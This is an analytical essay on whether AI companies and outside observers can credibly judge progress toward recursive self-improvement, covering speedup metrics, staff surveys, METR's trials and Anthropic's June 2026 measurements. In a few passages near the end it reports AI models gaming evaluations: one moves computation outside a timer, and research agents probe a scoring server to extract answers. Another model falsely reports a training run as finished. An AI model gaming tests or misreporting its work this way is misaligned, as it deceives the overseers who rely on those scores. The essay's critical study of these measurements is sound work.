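# Whether AI labs and outside commentators can credibly judge progress toward recursive self-improvement

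## What is being measured, and why the companies hold the evidence

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes full RSI as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and acknowledges that "We are not there yet." OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, according to Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

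The companies do claim a partial form, AI research automation, which is the use of AI for some of the work of developing AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over a little or a lot of each step. If it takes over enough, each generation of models should bring the next one sooner, and governments and safety researchers would have less time to respond. Most of the evidence on whether that is already happening is held by a few companies that sell AI, raise money on its prospects and have promised precautions if it becomes too powerful.

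### Four quantities that share the word "speedup"

Capability in tests is what a model achieves on a fixed task under fixed conditions. At every release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warned in a footnote that this does not mean it now trains its models 52 times faster, since the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

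Usage is how much AI a company employs in its own work. As of May 2026, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase. OpenAI counts the working time of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and reported 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each human workday in its research organisation. Such figures measure the effort that goes into research, but they are easy to mistake for measures of results. Kahn made this mistake in his opening sentence when he described OpenAI's figure as three days of research "output" per human day. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a day of effort but no output.

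Individual speed-up is how many times faster or more productive one worker is with AI than without it. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with AI. The company believed the true figure was somewhat lower.

Acceleration is how fast a developer's models improve now compared with how fast they improved before. It can differ widely from how much AI speeds up individual staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two figures from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing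 about 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because the steps that AI has not sped up still limit the overall pace (computer scientists call this Amdahl's law).

For RSI, the important quantity is the acceleration that AI causes. The other three are at best indirect evidence. They are also easier to collect and usually give larger numbers, which probably explains much of their popularity.

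### Acceleration as a ratio of slopes

Measuring acceleration requires scoring AI models on a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, builds such a scale with a two-parameter logistic model from item response theory, a branch of statistics used in school testing. Each AI model i gets an ability θᵢ. Each question j gets a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the AI model answers correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher and the discrimination is 1, the chance is about 73%. Fitting the logistic model to many benchmark results yields one ability score per AI model, called a capability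 index. Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

Take an invented developer whose best model rises from 100 to 120 points over two years, and then from 120 to 140 in the next twelve months. The earlier slope is 10 points a year and the current slope 20, so

acceleration = current slope ÷ earlier slope = 20 ÷ 10 = 2.

In one year the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. A rival that gained 20 points a year throughout would have an acceleration of exactly 1, however good its models were. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so the index can use arbitrary points. But the ratio does depend on the logistic assumption, the mix of benchmarks and the date the analyst uses to separate "before" from "now". An analyst who picks that date after looking at the curve can usually find one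 that makes the conclusion look stronger.

Attributing faster progress to AI is harder than measuring it. The invented developer may also have bought more computing power (compute), hired more people, found better data or had a good idea. Estimating AI's contribution requires estimating how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, and no company runs that experiment on itself. Suppose the answer were 14 points a year. AI would then account for 6 of the 10 extra points, a majority of the acceleration, but would have multiplied the pace by only 20 ÷ 14, or about 1.4. So "progress has doubled", "most of the increase is due to AI" and "AI has not doubled our progress" can all be true of one company at the same time. This matters because the threshold Anthropic set for itself, a factor of 2, refers to the acceleration that AI causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training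 compute did not explain what it saw at Anthropic, but several explanations other than AI remain.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Anthropic wrote that public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. This view is convenient for Anthropic because it makes the company's own data indispensable, but it also seems to be right. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at or with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reached much the same view. They note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely ignore the choice of research ideas, and that it is unclear how far better scores carry over to a real workplace with its frictions.

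Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models. METR learned of three at Anthropic, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. These models contradict the view that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The newsletter writer thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still defend that view.

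Suppose the invented developer keeps its 140-point model in-house, and its best public model came out nine months into the year with 132 points. An outsider sees a gain of 12 points in nine months, or 16 a year, and computes an acceleration of 1.6. An insider, who knows about the 140-point model, computes 2, and both calculations are correct for the data each person has.

Even complete benchmark scores would not show why a company's models improved, because they don't record how many people worked on a model, how much compute went into experiments, or how many training runs failed before one succeeded. Two companies could report identical curves, one because AI agents now weed out bad experiments early and the other because it doubled its staff. Chan and colleagues ask companies to track, among other measurements, researcher headcount, how compute is divided between uses, the capital share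 of research spending, and how researchers spend their time. They think outsiders could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. For researchers' time, they suggest that third parties build the tracking software, but someone inside the company would have to run it.

METR's access gives an idea of what a serious attempt at attribution requires. According to METR's summary, as quoted by thezvi, the material included scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, surveys of staff by team and about 15 interviews. Almost none of this is public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the frontier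 labs.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The most obvious incentive is money. Anthropic filed an S-1, which registers shares for public sale, in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi cites the filing's figure of $141.1 billion raised by the end of June. He reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", which he equates with RSI, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Investors who pay that price are paying largely for models that do not exist yet, and evidence that today's models are helping to build them supports the price. Other AI companies are in a similar position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, noted that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had listed in June and that observers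 expect OpenAI to follow next year.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* pointed out in 2025 that valuations depend on investors' belief that a company holds a technical edge, so hiding its best work can hurt a company's valuation. It also mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival firms. When talent costs that much, a reputation for being closest to the breakthrough is a valuable recruiting advantage. This is evidence of how much companies stand to gain from appearing to lead, but it does not show that any particular company inflated a particular number.

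Companies also want things from governments. Anthropic argued in its June essay that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and announced conversations with policymakers about this. OpenAI published its usage figures on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped for voluntary slowdowns and called for mandatory safety rules. Such proposals look more urgent when reported progress is faster, so both companies have a reason to prefer figures that show rapid progress, even though they may be entirely sincere.

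### Reasons to understate

The leading developers have written policies that tie precautions to capability levels, so a company that rates its own model as dangerous commits itself to extra work. For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and Kahn reports that preliminary evidence of its abilities led the company to add further internal security restrictions.

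Something similar may have affected Anthropic's published statements about automated research, which appear in its risk reports (its periodic arguments about how dangerous its current models are). METR (2026) judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said, according to ETV Bharat, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the private version sounded less certain than the public one. This shows that Anthropic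 published an error in its own favor, but it doesn't prove intent, because people who estimate a fast-growing quantity from old data tend to come out low.

Regulation creates a similar incentive. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's share filing listed "sweeping regulatory responses" to a serious AI incident among the things that could hurt its business. Companies also keep information from rivals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish defended the decision on commercial and safety grounds, and accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. The removed evidence might support either a higher or a lower estimate than the published one.

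These opposite pressures can act on one company in the same month because they apply to different quantities. No safety threshold depends on the share of code that Claude writes, so Anthropic loses little by reporting a large share, but one does depend on how much acceleration AI causes. The pressures should therefore produce generous usage figures and cautious statements about acceleration, which roughly matches Anthropic's publications of June and August 2026. But an honest company would produce the same pattern, because usage really is further along than acceleration.

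### Are warnings costly?

A common reply to the charge of hype is that alarming statements about their own products are an odd way for these companies to sell them. This reply has some merit, because a public warning gives regulators, journalists and plaintiffs something to quote. It can also bring unwelcome coverage in the week of a share registration, as when David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race toward greater AI autonomy even as it admits that safety may not keep up.

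The counter-reply is that calling a product dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. Inc. Russia, reporting on a later version of the filing, remarked that such frightening statements may be partly marketing, and Anthropic presents the share offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Yet thezvi read the same prospectus as playing the danger down for investors. Attentive readers disagree about whether the prospectus exaggerates or minimises the danger, so its tone is a poor guide to how great the danger is.

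Disclosure rules weaken the evidence further. Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that they commonly list a great many. A competent lawyer would list runaway AI whether the danger was near or remote, so its inclusion is little evidence of how near it is.

### A test of credibility in terms of probability

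The lawyer's list suggests a general test of a company's statement, which is how much more likely the company is to make it when it is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the statement is true after we hear it equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities.

In an invented example, Firm A announces success 95% of the time when it has succeeded and 60% of the time when it has not. A listener who starts at even odds and hears the announcement should put the probability of success at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. Firm B admits, against its own interest, that its models have crossed a threshold that obliges it to spend heavily on safeguards. It would make this admission 50% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, so the same listener should put the probability that it is true at 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%.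 Firm B's statement is much stronger evidence, even though Firm B conceals the truth half the time and Firm A hardly ever does, because Firm B is 10 times as likely to make its statement when it is true as when it is false. The same ratio for Firm A is about 1.6.

If Firm A instead announces nothing, the probability that it has succeeded drops to about 11%, because it would almost certainly have announced a success. Firm B's silence lowers the probability only to about 34%. The lack of an announcement that a company has crossed a threshold is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

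Nobody knows the true percentages for any real company, and people will disagree about which statements run against its interest. What an outsider can do is look for features that push the ratio up or down. Freedom to choose the measure is one. Imagine a firm with five independent measures of progress, each with a 20% chance of looking impressive even though nothing important has changed. The chance that at least one of them looks impressive is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the firm can publish that one without a single false number. Four questions cover most of what matters, and they apply to every claim examined in the later sections:

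- Who chose the measure, and did they choose it before or after seeing the results?
- Who took the measurement? This includes the case in which a company's own AI model does the rating.
- Who can recompute it? A company that expects outsiders to repeat the calculation has more to lose from a false figure, so even the possibility of a check adds to the credibility of the claim.
- Whose interest does the result serve? The answer has to refer to a particular number at a particular time, because a high figure for acceleration may help a company with investors and hurt it under its own safety policy.

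## Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is easy, and AI companies do it often. But to answer, researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. In 2025 METR tested software developers on this comparison and found that they did it badly.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, according to an account of the trial on IBM's website. For each of the 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. This prevented developers from saving AI for the tasks where they expected it to help, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard. When METR allowed AI, most developers used Cursor Pro,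 a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

METR also collected forecasts from the developers and outside experts, and asked the developers again at the end of the study. The changes in completion time below come from the paper's abstract, as reproduced in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The last column converts them into the "times as fast" form that AI companies prefer.

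| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 0.84x |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had taken about 80 minutes with it, but they had actually taken about 119.

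The slowdown finding is now dated. It applies to AI tools from February to June 2025 and to developers who knew their code so well that an assistant could give them unusually little help. METR examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. It could not fully rule out that the experiment's design produced the result, but thought the design was unlikely to be the main cause. Even at the time, Language Log noted that Claude 4 might do better, and Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, thought it already did.

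The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant to company surveys. They had just worked both with and without AI on the same projects, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that it could not yet explain why. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, suggested that AI feels like a button that might solve the whole problem. He thinks people keep pressing it, even though it rarely works, because that is more fun than the alternative. If he is right, developers may have mistaken pleasant work for fast work, but this is one participant's guess. Nobody knows whether the error is as large with tools that can finish whole tasks on their own.

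### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably lowered its estimate of the speed-up.

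An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 developers, 50 save 10% of their time with AI and the other 50 save 50%, so the true average saving is 30%. If 40 of the developers who gain most refuse to join the experiment, the remaining 60 save about 17% on average. Even if the experimenter randomises every task perfectly, the result will be little more than half of the true figure.

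The new data had two other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who was willing to join. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, and Becker and colleagues consider those developers' time records unreliable. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, it is unclear whether to count an hour or 20 minutes for each task, and the choice changes the estimated speed-up by a factor of three.

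Developers' refusals to work without AI show that they value it, but not how much time it saves them. The refusals are some evidence of a large speed-up, since people rarely insist on a tool that gets in their way. But the developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping when it was slowing them down, and a developer may refuse to give up AI simply because work without it has become tedious.

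Randomised trials of how much AI speeds up researchers are likely to become harder to run just as their results become more important, because fewer people will volunteer to work without AI as it becomes more useful. Surveys avoid this recruitment problem because respondents only have to imagine working without AI.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic worded its March 2026 poll fairly carefully. It asked the 130 respondents how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless." The median answer of 4x therefore reflects the total benefit of AI tools to date, not the gain from Mythos Preview over the previous model.

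Anthropic did not say how far below 4x it thought the true figure was, but gave two reasons for its doubt. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition in the question, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. The admission makes Anthropic's account more credible, though a company risks little by admitting doubt without giving a number.

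*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a strict reading of the 4x figure called "serial labor acceleration". Under this reading, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The extra speed would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The author considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provide this, and asks what the company meant when it described the 4x as consistent with its own experience. A respondent thinking only of the projects on which AI helps most could honestly answer "4x" even if the strict reading were false.

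The October 2026 polls were less formal, with staff answering on Slack. The average of about 12x among users of the most capable internal model was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead describes the figure as "up to" 12 times, which would make it a maximum rather than an average. Infobae adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person is not the same as speeding up the whole company. METR had earlier criticised the small survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and framing.

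If 12x is a mean, a few enthusiasts could account for much of it. If nine people answer 3x and one answers 100x, the median is 3x but the mean is 12.7x. Real answers seem to be skewed in this way. *wunan's shortform* quotes a comment from an online discussion saying that heavy users surveyed for an earlier Anthropic model reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. The rise from 4x in March to 12x in October therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the speedup tripled, because the March figure is a median and the October figure is apparently a mean from a different group of people.

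### How the answers go wrong

The hardest part of answering the poll is imagining the work without AI. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June essay had not personally written any code for about five months. Such a person has to estimate how fast they would now code without AI, and being out of practice lowers that estimate. The speedup from AI then looks larger even if the AI has not improved.

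The developers in METR's trial overstated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). Applying the same correction to Anthropic's March poll would reduce its 4x figure to about 2.7x, which is considerably lower but still a speedup. This is only an illustration, because there is no good reason to expect exactly the same error among different people using much stronger tools.

Some of the extra output also consists of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude fell into this category. Such work can be valuable, but if a task was not worth a week of someone's time before, a tool that does it in an hour has not saved the company a week. In the extreme case where these extra tasks are worthless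 and make up 27% of someone's output, a reported 4x falls to about 2.9x. The March question was meant to exclude such tasks, since it specified projects that people would have worked on without AI. It is unclear how strictly respondents applied this, because they had to judge which of their current projects would have existed without it.

Self-selection probably biases polls upward and trials downward. People who depend most on AI refuse to join an experiment that takes it away, but they may be the keenest to answer a poll about how much it helps. The people who reported 12x in October were those using the best internal model, and a company has good reason to give early access to the teams that can do the most with it. If that happened, their average would be too high for the staff as a whole, even if every answer were accurate.

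Loyalty may inflate the answers further, because Anthropic's employees are rating their employer's main product and many of them presumably own shares in the company. Nobody has measured how much this affects the polls. The open-source developers also overestimated the benefit of their tools, even though they had no such stake in them. So removing the effect of loyalty, for instance by making the polls anonymous, would not be enough to make the answers accurate.

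### Amdahl's law

Suppose that the 12x is correct for the work on which AI helps. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of the project that work makes up. Let p be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k the speed-up on that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part, plus p / k for the rest. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

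S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

A 12x speed-up on half of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12), or about 1.85x. On 90% of the work, it gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 12), or about 5.7x. If AI helps with only half of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 2x, however fast the AI is, because the other half takes as long as before.

The share p must refer to how people spent their time before AI, and it is easy to use their current time by mistake. In the 90% case, the tenth of the original work that AI doesn't speed up takes 57% of the shortened project. An analyst who looked only at a current timesheet would conclude that AI speeds up 43% of the work and would greatly underestimate its effect.

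Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. When its staff began producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company also had far more new ideas and tools than it could pursue. With both problems, individual engineers can report enormous gains while finished work piles up.

For AI research, computing power is probably the most important limit of this kind. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a training run that needs a thousand chips for three days still needs them however quickly someone wrote the code. For example, a project might take five days of staff work and five days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes 90% of the staff work 12 times as fast, it speeds up 45% of the whole project. The staff then finish their own part 5.7 times as fast, but the whole project is only about 1.7 times as fast (S ≈ 1.7). Running more projects in parallel does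 not help much if they all compete for the same chips.

This limit applies to a fixed list of experiments, but AI can also change the list. It can make training code more efficient, stop a failing run early, or help researchers choose experiments that teach them more per hour of computing. Chan and colleagues therefore say only that compute bottlenecks "could dampen" an acceleration. Turning a staff survey into a forecast requires an estimate of how much compute AI can save in these ways, which the survey doesn't provide.

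By Amdahl's formula, speeding up about 55% of the research process by 12x would double the overall pace, which is close to METR's own estimate for Anthropic. This does not show that AI helps with 55% of the work there, because the 12x figure is unreliable and doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve.

### Estimating the speed-up from code instead

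It is possible to avoid asking for opinions and start from what people produce. In a July staff note, METR (2026) presents one author's attempt, which begins from Anthropic's figure that its engineers now produce 8 times as much code. Suppose that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI and that AI gives no help with anything else. The note uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining different inputs into one output. In this formula the speed-up equals the code multiple raised to the power of coding's original share of time, so

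speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Amdahl's law gives only about 1.8 for an 8x speed-up on half of the work. It assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, researchers can use plentiful code in place of some other work, for instance by running an extra test instead of debating the likely result. The note also tries a wider family of such functions and gets 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the range falls to 2.33 to 2.66.

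These narrow ranges could easily seem more precise than they are, because they leave out the uncertainty about the starting figure. The note warns that new code may not be equivalent to old code, for example because AI writes more lines to do the same job. If half the code that engineers now produce were padding, the multiple would be 4 rather than 8, and the formula would give 2. Help with tasks other than coding would raise the estimate. Still, a figure between 2x and 3x seems more plausible than the median answer from March, and anyone who disagrees can change an assumption and recompute it.

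### What repeated surveys can show

A survey is better evidence of how much the speedup has changed than of how large it is, provided the question, the mix of respondents and their bias stay the same. If staff always overstate their gains by the same factor, that factor cancels when an analyst divides this quarter's answer by last quarter's. By this reasoning, the doubling between the Mythos 5 figure and the October figure is better evidence than the 12x itself. But the bias at Anthropic probably changes, since staff remember less each month about working without AI.

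Even a real doubling of the speed-up on AI-assisted work can raise a company's overall speed only slightly. If AI helps with half of the work, increasing the speed-up on that half from 6x to 12x raises the overall speed from 1.71x to 1.85x, a gain of 8%. If AI helps with 90% of the work, the same increase raises the overall speed from 4x to 5.7x, a gain of 43%. A series of polls cannot distinguish these cases unless someone also records how staff divide their time.

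Surveys can also compare teams by asking them the same question. Chan and colleagues consider surveys one of the more straightforward ways to find out whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research, and note that randomised trials take significantly more effort. They recommend that third parties design the surveys, which would stop a company from choosing the wording that produces the best number. An outside designer could also insist on a random sample, so that the most enthusiastic AI users do not dominate the answers.

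No staff survey can establish how fast a company's models are improving, or how much of any acceleration AI has caused. Respondents see their own work, but very few see the company's compute budget or the scores of every internal model. Anthropic's polls are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of the company's progress, as METR concluded, but also with a much smaller effect. METR, as quoted by thezvi, described the staff reports as "challenging to interpret".

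An AI company could make its surveys much more informative by running a small trial alongside them. METR depends on volunteers, who can refuse to work without AI, but an employer can assign a random sample of tasks to be done without it and compare the measured speedup with the same people's survey answers. The company would then know roughly how much to discount an answer of 12x. It would lose some working days, which matters when it is racing competitors, and the result might embarrass it.

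## Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI building AI

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. It presents a staff poll, with a median answer of 4x, and several measurements of Claude's work. The measurements seem more reliable than the poll because they don't depend on anyone imagining work without AI. Each still has a weakness, and Anthropic disclosed many of these, some only in footnotes.

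### Lines of code

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is Claude's share of the lines merged into the company's production codebase. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but according to a footnote, they were including scripts and experimental code. The company calls its 80% figure conservative because the attribution software misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human wrote.

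Engineers still direct and review this code, so the share is weak evidence about who decides what to build. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thinks more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap."

Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives a different baseline, 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two versions can't both be exactly right. The discrepancy is probably careless wording, but only someone with the data could confirm that.

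Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," but it doesn't estimate how large the overstatement is. The comparison with 2024 also seems rather loose. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are presumably not writing 60% more of it by hand, so either much of the remainder is auto-generated or Claude's true share is well above 80%.

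Even a correct productivity figure would overstate the acceleration of progress. Anthropic had written in April, in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling each person's output, because research effort has diminishing returns.

Anthropic relies mostly on opinion to judge the quality of Claude's code. Many of its staff believe the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though the company admits they do not all agree. Anthropic states this judgement as fact elsewhere in the essay, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quoted that version.

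### Sessions that needed no correction

Anthropic also measured how often its staff's Claude Code sessions succeeded. A Claude model rated the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without requiring corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic cautions under the chart that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

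A change in workload would have to be very large to produce a 50-point rise, so Claude has almost certainly become better at such tasks. But a session without corrections can still contain errors. The April system card describes a session in which Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial and the user caught four factual errors. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. A less careful user might not have corrected any of these errors.

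Suppose Claude succeeds in half of its sessions and users notice 80% of the failures. If the judge relies on their corrections, the measured success rate is 60%. If users then come to trust Claude and notice only 40% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 80%, although Claude has not improved. A judge that reads the whole session should catch some of the errors users miss, but Anthropic did not report how often its judge agreed with human raters.

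### Making training code run faster

The training-code task, in which Claude's speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x, has the cleanest design of the set. Anthropic fixed the goal and the scoring in advance, and the score depends mostly on measured run time. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. Anthropic concluded that in this part of research Claude had gone from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year."

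The multiples probably exaggerate the gap between Claude and a person. The April system card also reports a task in which the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 4x speedup on that task with one hour of human work and a 200x speedup with eight hours, so eight times the work yields fifty times the speedup. If speedups on the training-code task scale similarly, the 13-fold difference between 52x and 4x corresponds to a much smaller difference in human effort.

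The system card also shows that the measured gain depends heavily on the task. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the training-code result more than tripled, from 16.5x to 51.9x, while the kernel result rose only from 252x to 399x. On the kernel task, Claude Opus 4.6, released between those two models, scored 190x with the standard software around it and 427x with an experimental version, so the software made more difference than the model. Of the six tasks in the card's table, the one in the June essay had the largest proportional gain. Anthropic may have picked it because it most resembles AI research, but the essay left out the other five.

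Mythos Preview also cheated on this task by moving the computation into a function that the timer did not cover. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems, and people checked the top-scoring runs by hand. Outsiders have to trust that these checks caught everything.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's main evidence about research judgement comes from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won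 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human's choice had room for improvement, and says that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

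This selection favors the model because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. If a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other, the model will choose well in 80% of those moments. It will win 80% of the comparisons without being any better than the researcher. A model that chose well only 64% of the time would be clearly worse than the researcher, but it would still win 64% of the comparisons.

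How often a model would win across a whole research session depends on how common detours are. Let d be their share of all decisions, and suppose for simplicity that every other decision is strong. Then

overall win rate = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. To win half the time, it would need about 68% of decisions to be detours, and a research team that went wrong that often would make little progress. These figures are rough because the 20% covers several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how often decisions are detours.

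Selection biases the trend less, because every model faced the same 129 moments. But with a sample this size, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and the total improvement is 13 points. The models have probably improved, but it's unclear by how much. Hindsight also affects the result, because a judge who knows the researcher's idea failed may prefer almost any alternative, and one who knows it worked may be too hard on the model's suggestion. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal," which seems about right.

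### A research project run by agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did most of the research themselves. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The problem mirrors that of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible student − weak teacher)

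Each term is a test score. The best possible student is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the trained student 70% and the best possible student 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open Qwen models as teacher and student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat dataset and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

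The comparison favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede essentially turned the final test into practice material. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. None of the authors had predicted such tricks, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

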